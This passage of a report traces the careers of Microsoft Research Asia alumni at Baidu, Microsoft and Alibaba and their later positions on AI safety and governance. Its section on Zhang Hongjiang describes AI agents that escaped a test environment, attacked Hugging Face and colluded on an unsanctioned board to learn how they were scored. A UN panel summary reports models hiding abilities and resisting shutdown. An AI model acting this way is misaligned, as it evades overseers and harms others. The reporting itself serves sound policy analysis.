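Li has the strongest claim. The self-driving project started under him in 2013, and he also hired Ng, a Stanford researcher who had founded Google Brain, Google's AI project. Baidu put Ng in charge of its laboratories in Beijing and Silicon Valley in May 2014, four months before Zhang came (Baidu, 2014). Li also had a commercial motive. Baidu was losing ground because people were moving from computers to phones, where Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were stronger and search advertising earned less. *Will Baidu's “All in AI” Strategy Bring It Back* (Zhang and Wu, 2021) attributes the company's decision to that decline and says it tried other sources of revenue first.

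Lu's arrival in January 2017 reduced Zhang's independence. Baidu announced that every business unit head would report to Lu with immediate effect, according to Shine's *Baidu appoints new president*. Unless Baidu made an exception for Zhang, he now reported to Lu rather than directly to Li. Baidu reportedly also made Lu head of its self-driving division that March, a month before it announced Apollo. Apollo's open design therefore probably owes more to Lu than to Zhang, although Zhang spoke for the platform in public and chaired the alliance.

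Zhang outlasted the other two famous recruits, Ng, who left after less than three years, and Lu, who gave up his post after about eighteen months. In March 2019, Baidu announced Zhang's retirement and a plan to promote younger managers, and Li praised Zhang's contributions in an internal letter (Fan, 2019, *Baidu president to retire in October*). Zhang's most distinctive work was turning research that others had started into something Baidu could sell to businesses.

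Two other lab alumni worked more directly on the technology. Wang Haifeng had been at Baidu for more than four years when Zhang arrived. He built up its work on language and machine translation, took over the AI Group when Ng left, and became chief technology officer in 2019. His responsibilities included PaddlePaddle, Baidu's software for building AI models, and later the Ernie language models. He had also worked on language processing at MSRA, though he had already studied it for his doctorate before joining the lab.

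Wang Jingdong is a clearer example of someone the lab trained. He joined MSRA in 2007, straight after his doctorate in Hong Kong, and rose to senior principal research manager. His research there covered image classification, object detection and human pose estimation, all of which help self-driving cars interpret a street. When he moved to Baidu, the car-industry news site Gasgoo reported speculation that he would run its self-driving laboratory, which had lost its leader. He reportedly became chief scientist for computer vision instead.

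Wang Haifeng joined Baidu before Zhang did, and Wang Jingdong joined about two years after Zhang left, so Zhang's contacts don't explain either appointment. Baidu's best-known hires provide no evidence that he recruited through his network from the lab.

### Shum's group at Microsoft

Shum stayed at Microsoft for twelve years after leaving the lab, so his record there is evidence of MSRA's influence on its parent company rather than on a Chinese company. He spent six of those years developing Bing before taking charge of technology and research in 2013.

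Microsoft (2016) announced the AI and Research Group on 29 September. The group had more than 5,000 people and placed Microsoft Research, including MSRA, under the same head as Bing, the voice assistant Cortana and the robotics teams. Bing and Cortana came from the division of Lu, who was leaving because of an old injury. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced the new group and Lu's departure in one message, which MSPoweruser's *Satya Nadella's email to Microsoft employees* (2016) reprinted.

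The group aimed to develop digital assistants such as Cortana, add AI to Microsoft's existing programs, sell capabilities such as speech recognition to outside developers, and build an AI supercomputer that anyone could use through Azure. Shum argued on Microsoft's blog that isolated laboratories could no longer produce this kind of innovation, because researchers also needed products running at large scale.

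MSRA had faced a smaller version of this problem while Shum was there, and Microsoft responded with the Advanced Technology Center. Shum's group had the same purpose, so he may have drawn on that experience. But the center was a new engineering team within a lab, while Shum's group placed a whole research organisation beside existing product teams. Shum also said he had worked on both research and product teams, so he may have learned as much about the problem in six years at Bing as he did at MSRA.

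By September 2017 the group had nearly 8,000 people, about 60 per cent more than at the start. Some of the growth came from transfers within the company, including the Azure Machine Learning team, and from acquisitions such as the Montreal start-up Maluuba. Insiders told GeekWire that a researcher's method for recognising emotions had reached cloud customers within weeks, when it might once have taken months. Shum said he was "not overly thinking about making money" from many of the new applications. Samir Diwan, a former Microsoft manager, expected the real gains to take years.

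The group did not keep all its product teams for that long. In March 2018 Nadella moved the AI platform and the speech and vision products to Scott Guthrie, the head of the cloud division (Nadella, 2018, *Satya Nadella email to employees*). Azure Machine Learning returned to Guthrie after roughly a year under Shum. Nadella presented this as a sign of success, since research was now moving into products quickly, and told the teams to take guidance on AI from Shum. Shum kept research and Bing but lost direct authority over much of what Microsoft sold to developers.

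### Aether

In July 2017, Microsoft announced Aether (AI and ethics in engineering and research), an internal ethics panel with members from every division. It advised Nadella and the other senior leaders, and met about every two weeks in its first months.

In his 2018 email, Nadella credits Shum and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, with establishing Aether. *Aether Committee*, an account on the website of the Microsoft scientist Eric Horvitz, states that Horvitz and Smith founded it in 2016 and names Horvitz as chair. Horvitz has an obvious interest in claiming credit, but Xconomy's *Microsoft Paints Picture of Helpful A.I., Deployed to Benefit Humans* also reported in July 2017 that he would lead the panel. He ran a research unit inside Shum's group at the time. Most likely Shum sponsored Aether as a senior executive and Horvitz did the work.

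Aether's most practical work was reviewing sensitive uses of AI. A product team had to submit a system for review if it was reasonably likely to injure someone, restrict human rights, or affect a person's legal position or access to things such as credit, jobs and housing. Specialists compared each case with earlier ones, advised the team, and took the hardest cases to the full committee. Horvitz writes that some reviews led Microsoft to turn customers down or limit what it sold them, though he names none of them. In 2019 Microsoft created an Office of Responsible AI, which took over the reviews, and Aether went back to giving advice. The review procedure outlasted Shum's time at Microsoft, but there is little evidence connecting its design to him and none connecting it to MSRA.

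### The 2019 email and OpenAI

US court cases have made public some messages in which Microsoft executives privately assessed the company's AI work. These messages are better evidence than its announcements because the executives were discussing where to spend money.

OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, had been using Azure at a large discount. In August 2017 its co-founder Sam Altman asked Nadella for much more computing, worth about $300 million at list prices, to train AI players for the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives thought the cost was far too high. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) quotes Shum as writing in the same discussion that he had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range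 of human abilities). It also reports that Nadella couldn't tell how the research would help Microsoft, but noticed that OpenAI was pushing AI harder than any of Microsoft's own teams. Microsoft turned the request down, and OpenAI took the Dota project to Google.

Shum's remark was accurate but incomplete. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was also sceptical, and complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used to train AI. But Scott had changed his mind by 12 June 2019, when he emailed Nadella and Bill Gates. The email, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Scott, 2019), became public as a heavily redacted exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against Google, according to *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024).

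Scott's main example was BERT, Google's published language model. Microsoft tried to reproduce the large version, which had 340 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Although Microsoft could copy Google's design, training took about six months because Microsoft's infrastructure was not good enough. Google had already had the model for at least six months before that, so it had a year to put BERT into products and start on something larger. Scott found very able people in Bing, vision and speech, but their core deep-learning teams were very small and their ambitions limited. He concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

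This is a serious mark against Shum's record, since he was responsible for Bing and the company's overall AI strategy. An AI supercomputer was his group's fourth aim in 2016, yet nearly three years later Microsoft struggled to train one medium-sized model. But he does not bear all the blame, because Guthrie's division ran the data centres and, from March 2018, the AI infrastructure and the speech and vision products. Most of Scott's email remains secret, and he may have assigned responsibility more precisely in those parts.

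In 2016, Shum boasted of new records in speech and image recognition. The image record came from MSRA, where a team had trained a network with 152 layers in 2015, far deeper than earlier ones. This is direct evidence of the lab's value to Microsoft. It also makes Scott's complaint easier to understand, because Microsoft had researchers who could invent a better network but had not built the machines and large teams needed to train the biggest ones.

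In June 2019 Scott and the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, asked Microsoft's board to approve $1 billion for OpenAI. According to GeekWire's report on his testimony, Scott warned that without OpenAI, gaps in experience and talent would make Microsoft's own programme slow and risky. Gates preferred to build the technology in-house. Nadella testified that he and Scott drove the decision because OpenAI's work on large language models looked more promising than the alternatives. GeekWire's account of the court papers names these four in the 2019 discussions and does not mention Shum. Elon Musk's lawyers chose the documents to support his lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, so Shum's absence does not prove that he had no part. The board approved the money, and within six months the two companies had built a supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

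Microsoft announced Shum's departure on 13 November 2019. In his farewell letter, translated in Synced's *Head of Microsoft AI and Research Harry Shum Is Leaving the Company* (2019), he wrote of new challenges "beyond Microsoft and beyond business" and mentioned no disagreement. He was due to leave on 1 February, according to BNN Bloomberg, but Microsoft's *Harry Shum* gives 1 March 2020 as the end of his post. He agreed to continue advising Nadella and Gates. Scott, who had come to Microsoft from LinkedIn and had never worked at MSRA, took over Shum's duties on the day of the announcement.

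## From 2018: research institutes, AI safety and governance

All four men moved to research institutes as they gave up running companies. Zhang Hongjiang became founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit institute, in 2018. Ya-Qin Zhang founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) in 2020, the year after he left Baidu, and Wang Jian took over Zhejiang Lab in 2023. Shum reportedly set up an institute in Shenzhen. Most of them also advise national or international bodies on AI, but they disagree about what matters most. The two Zhangs warn of catastrophe and want governments to act together to prevent it, while Wang Jian talks mainly about spreading AI and giving it better data.

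### Zhang Hongjiang's case for slowing down

BAAI is one of the state-backed laboratories central to Chinese AI research, according to the newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* Yicai Global's interview with Zhang Hongjiang, *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*, describes him as still holding the title of founding chairman. The title is probably honorary, since the computer scientist Huang Tiejun is widely reported to have become chairman in 2024. Zhang is now a partner at Source Code Capital, a Chinese venture capital firm.

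In the interview, published in September 2026, Zhang argued that the world spends far too little on testing AI models and keeping them secure. He wants developers to put less effort into making models more capable and more into checking that they are reliable. He cited nuclear power as the example to follow, where he said most research money now goes to safety, to prevent another Chernobyl.

Zhang's main evidence was an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thought AI might have crossed a red line. The damage worried him less than the fact that nobody had designed the system to do harm. It had planned its own actions without recognising the danger. Zhang spoke of a single model, but the evaluator METR found in August 2026 that about 700 agents had joined the attack after communicating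 on an unsanctioned message board. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. This supports Zhang's point about intent and suggests that testing one agent at a time would miss some of the danger.

Zhang thinks AI will be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Nuclear tests and facilities leave physical traces that satellites and seismometers can detect, whereas a model is software. A small number of state institutions carry out nuclear tests, but companies all over the world develop AI in pursuit of commercial success. He therefore sees no hope in self-restraint by individual countries or companies and wants cross-border supervision.

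He is right about finished models, which people can copy and move easily. Training the most advanced models is easier to monitor. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body that includes Wang Jian, reported that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China 15 per cent. At several steps in the supply of advanced chips, one company has at least 80 per cent of the world market. Inspectors could track data centres and chip sales even if they could never find every copy of a model.

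The usual reply to Zhang is that a country that pauses may be overtaken by one that does not. He accepted that this could happen, but told Yicai, "National interests must yield in the face of risks to humanity's future survival." This is a reason for states to cooperate, but it leaves open what a government should do if its rival carries on. A pause by everyone would solve the problem only if each side could check that the others had stopped, which Zhang expects to be difficult. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if competitors in several countries stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of safety ratings from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit.

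### Ya-Qin Zhang and the International Dialogues

Ya-Qin Zhang has worked on these questions for longer and with more prominent partners. In October 2023 he started the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. At the first meeting, near Oxford, the scientists warned that AI might threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades and recommended that governments make developers register their models. They have since met in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

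In May 2024 Zhang co-authored *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a paper in *Science* led by Bengio. The group asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted developers to prove that their plans kept risks acceptable, so that regulators would not have to prove danger. They proposed that governments prepare rules in advance that would take effect automatically when models reached certain capabilities, and be ready to license or halt development of the most dangerous models.

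Zhang has reportedly made more modest proposals in his own speeches. He has asked developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to spend 10 per cent of their budgets on risk research, and has proposed linking every AI agent to a person or company legally responsible for it. The lower figure may reflect what he thinks Chinese companies would accept.

Zhang also signed a September 2024 statement by international experts. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) cites it in arguing for emergency planning. Seven months after the statement, President Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. The timing suggests that the statement may have influenced Xi, but nobody has shown that it did, and Chinese officials had many other advisers.

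The newest and most detailed proposals come from the London meeting, which the Royal Society hosted in April 2026. The signatories predicted that groups with very few resources would gain some of states' cyberattack abilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability. A model that reached a threshold would have to pass tests before release, and developers would delay release if necessary. The group thought voluntary promises were not enough and wanted a legal agreement, which it considered particularly important for open-weight models because anyone can download them and no developer can recall them. Developers would also give trusted defenders early access so that the defenders could repair weaknesses before attackers found them.

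For biology, the London group recommended removing the most dangerous knowledge from the training data of open-weight models. They expected this to gain time but not to be a lasting solution on its own. They also wanted mandatory checks on orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and levels of oversight for AI models similar to those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Like Zhang Hongjiang, they cited Chernobyl, but to argue that one disaster could destroy public trust in a whole technology.

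Ya-Qin Zhang helped start the meetings and has kept signing their joint statements, which suggests a settled opinion, although the statements are compromises and not every proposal in them should be attributed to him. He also sits on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), whose principles include human oversight and the ability to interrupt an AI system. His work on risk is largely separate from AIR's research, which is mostly about industrial uses of AI.

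### Wang Jian's official roles

Wang Jian has the most official positions of the four. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced an AI committee of about 170 specialists and named Wang its chief expert. Jiang and Cao (2024) reported in *China creates AI advisory body, with Alibaba Cloud founder as chief expert* that the committee would promote China's view of how to govern AI. Alibaba owns their newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*.

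Ya-Qin Zhang is one of five co-chairs, so two of the committee's six most senior members are lab alumni. China Daily's list of vice-chairs includes Ye Jieping, an Alibaba vice president, and executives from American companies such as AMD and Cisco. Alibaba and Zhejiang Lab also helped set up the World Internet Conference. Wang's appointment therefore reflects his standing in Hangzhou and his links to Alibaba at least as much as any past tie to MSRA.

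His other main role is on the United Nations panel, which has 40 members, only two of them from China. His term runs from 2026 to 2029. Members serve in a personal capacity, whereas the Wuzhen committee promotes a national point of view. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first full report in 2027.

The panel's central concern is what its members call an evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. The members said current tests provide weak evidence, partly because developers largely design their own tests and choose which results to share. Some models have also memorised the answers, and others can recognise a test and could hide their abilities. In laboratory experiments, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel found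 no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions.

Wang described the report much more cheerfully. In *下一个十年，杭州技术创新的锚点是科学数据* (2026), an interview with the province's main newspaper, Zhejiang Daily, he said the panel had treated open-source AI as important and had mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, two model families from Hangzhou. He called them the city's gift to the world. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) confirms that the panel mentioned both.

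Wang left out the other half of the panel's assessment. Its members found that open-weight models let a country keep sensitive data at home and protect the country from a foreign supplier that might withdraw access. But they also judged that the developer of such a model has almost no ability to prevent misuse, because others can retrain it for malicious purposes. Wang has an obvious reason to favour open models, since Alibaba owns Qwen. His name on the report does not prove that he accepts its warnings, because members did not have to endorse every point.

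Liang (2026), in *Alibaba Cloud founder*, reported in July that Wang also wanted the next generation of large models to use scientific data. Wang compares breaking text into tokens, the small units that language models process, to husking rice, because a model cannot use raw data any more than a person can eat unhusked grain. Scientific papers contain text about data, and X-rays and satellite pictures are data converted for human viewing, a step that machines do not need. Zhejiang Lab is building a model that represents text, computer code and scientific measurements in the same mathematical space, so that it can learn directly from the measurements.

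The interview contains nothing about catastrophic risk. Wang hopes AI will let people live better on fewer natural resources, and has asked whether future cities could manage on a tenth of what they use today. He is wary of forecasts. In 1985 he heard Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predict in Hangzhou that the next ten years would be the decade of AI, but he says he waited ten years and nothing happened.

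### Zhejiang Lab and the Chinese military

On 18 November 2026 *The New York Times* reported that Zhejiang Lab had strong ties to China's military. *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the newspaper found that researchers there had worked on automating cyberattacks and simulating war games. A Taiwanese summary, Newtalk's *黃仁勳曾讚他是英雄！《紐時》揭好友王堅涉解放軍關係* (2026), describes a paper by scholars from a Chinese air force academy and a postdoctoral researcher who listed the lab as their affiliation. They simulated ways to destroy a foreign aircraft carrier group supporting an island's independence, or force it to withdraw, in a scenario that closely resembles a war over Taiwan.

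The newspaper also reported that Wang Jian had served in 2025 as an expert adviser to the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military. This finding concerns him more directly than the others. The carrier paper is evidence about one researcher and does not show that Wang commissioned or approved it.

The report separately covered Nvidia's AI chips, which the United States restricts for sale to China. A Singapore company, Megaspeed, bought more than $4 billion worth of them, and people familiar with the arrangement told the newspaper that Alibaba was its main customer and backer. Alibaba could use the chips remotely in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The reporters could not establish whether any of Megaspeed's chips had gone to Zhejiang Lab. Some of the lab's research used Nvidia chips, but there is no evidence that the carrier simulation ran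 on Megaspeed's.

Alibaba called the report "groundless" and denied doing any military work. The denial and the findings about the lab could both be true, because Alibaba co-founded Zhejiang Lab in 2017 and the lab's researchers could work with the military without Alibaba's involvement. The reporters drew on hundreds of public Chinese documents, so others can check much of what they found about the lab. The account of Alibaba's chip supply relies more on unnamed sources.

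In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo which alleged that Alibaba gave the Chinese government and military access to customers' internet addresses, payment records and other data, according to Trivium China's *White House memo accuses Alibaba of supporting the PLA* (2025). Alibaba called this "complete nonsense". The memo also alleged that the company had helped the Chinese military against targets in the United States. It gave no details of the targets, according to Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025), so outsiders cannot test that claim.

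The United Nations panel on which Wang serves is unlikely to look into any of this because, according to Fudan University's summary, its mandate excludes military AI.

### Harry Shum since 2020

Shum reportedly founded the International Digital Economy Academy, a research institute in Shenzhen, in 2020. He also became a professor at Tsinghua and later chairman of the council of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

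Shum's clearest published views on safety are from his time at Microsoft, where he helped establish the ethics panel Aether. In 2018 he and Brad Smith wrote the foreword to *The Future Computed*, Microsoft's book of AI principles, including fairness, reliability, privacy and accountability. These are sensible rules for ordinary products, but they do not address the loss of control or mass attacks that worry the two Zhangs. Shum is not a chair of the Wuzhen committee or a member of the Singapore steering committee, and there is little evidence of his position on extreme risks.

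### What Alibaba and Baidu have done

None of the four is now an executive at Alibaba or Baidu. The World Economic Forum still lists Ya-Qin Zhang as chairman of Baidu's Apollo alliance, but that post gives him no authority over Baidu's language models.

China Daily reported that seventeen Chinese companies accepted voluntary safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China, and Alibaba and Baidu are widely reported to be among them. The commitments are general and reportedly include testing models before release. Neither company is known to have signed the international commitments agreed in Seoul in 2024, under which developers promised to publish the levels of risk they would not accept. But signing may not mean much. The Chinese developer Z.ai reportedly signed in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that it still had no published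 safety framework in 2026.

They found none at Alibaba either. In the July 2026 ratings, seven outside experts gave Alibaba Cloud an overall grade of D-, or 0.87 out of 4.3. The table compares its grades with the best among the nine companies.

| Area | Alibaba Cloud | Best grade |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | B- |
| Existential safety | F | D+ |
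| Governance and accountability | D- | B |
| Information sharing | D | B+ |

The score was slightly lower than the 0.98 that Alibaba Cloud received in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Alibaba Cloud rose from last of eight to sixth of nine, but only because xAI and DeepSeek fell below it and the newcomer Mistral did even worse. The reviewers thought Alibaba was more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. They also noted that it had two layers of safety work, one in the Qwen team and another in its security team.

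These grades may overlook Alibaba's internal work. The company did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so the reviewers had to rely on public documents. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and an organisation less worried about it might have chosen different measures. The reviewers are less likely to have erred through ignorance of China, since one of the seven, Zeng Yi, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing and co-chairs the committee that Wang Jian leads.

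The institute did not rate Baidu, but a Chinese alternative may eventually do so. In July 2026 Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, launched a new version of a platform that monitors more than 80 models from 16 companies for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Xinhua's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026) describes the platform without giving any company's results. Baidu's best-known statement on AI safety reportedly dates from 2018, when Robin Li announced that the highest principle of AI was to be safe and controllable. Ya-Qin Zhang was Baidu's president then, but Li ran the company, and nobody has reported that Zhang wrote the principle.

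The London proposals allow a more exact test of whether the alumni's ideas have reached the companies. Ya-Qin Zhang and his co-signatories most wanted thresholds and testing for releases of model weights, and Alibaba releases the weights of many Qwen models. Without a published framework, outsiders cannot tell what test result would make Alibaba withhold a model. Wang Jian's enthusiasm for open models matches the company's practice, but the company also has a commercial motive, since developers who adopt Qwen may rent Alibaba's cloud to run it.

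Chinese regulation has probably had more effect than any of these men. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers attributed Alibaba's rating largely to the rules it works under and criticised the company for leaving the most serious risks to the government. In September 2026 the government issued the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, and China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) welcomed the framework's attention to agents that act on their own.
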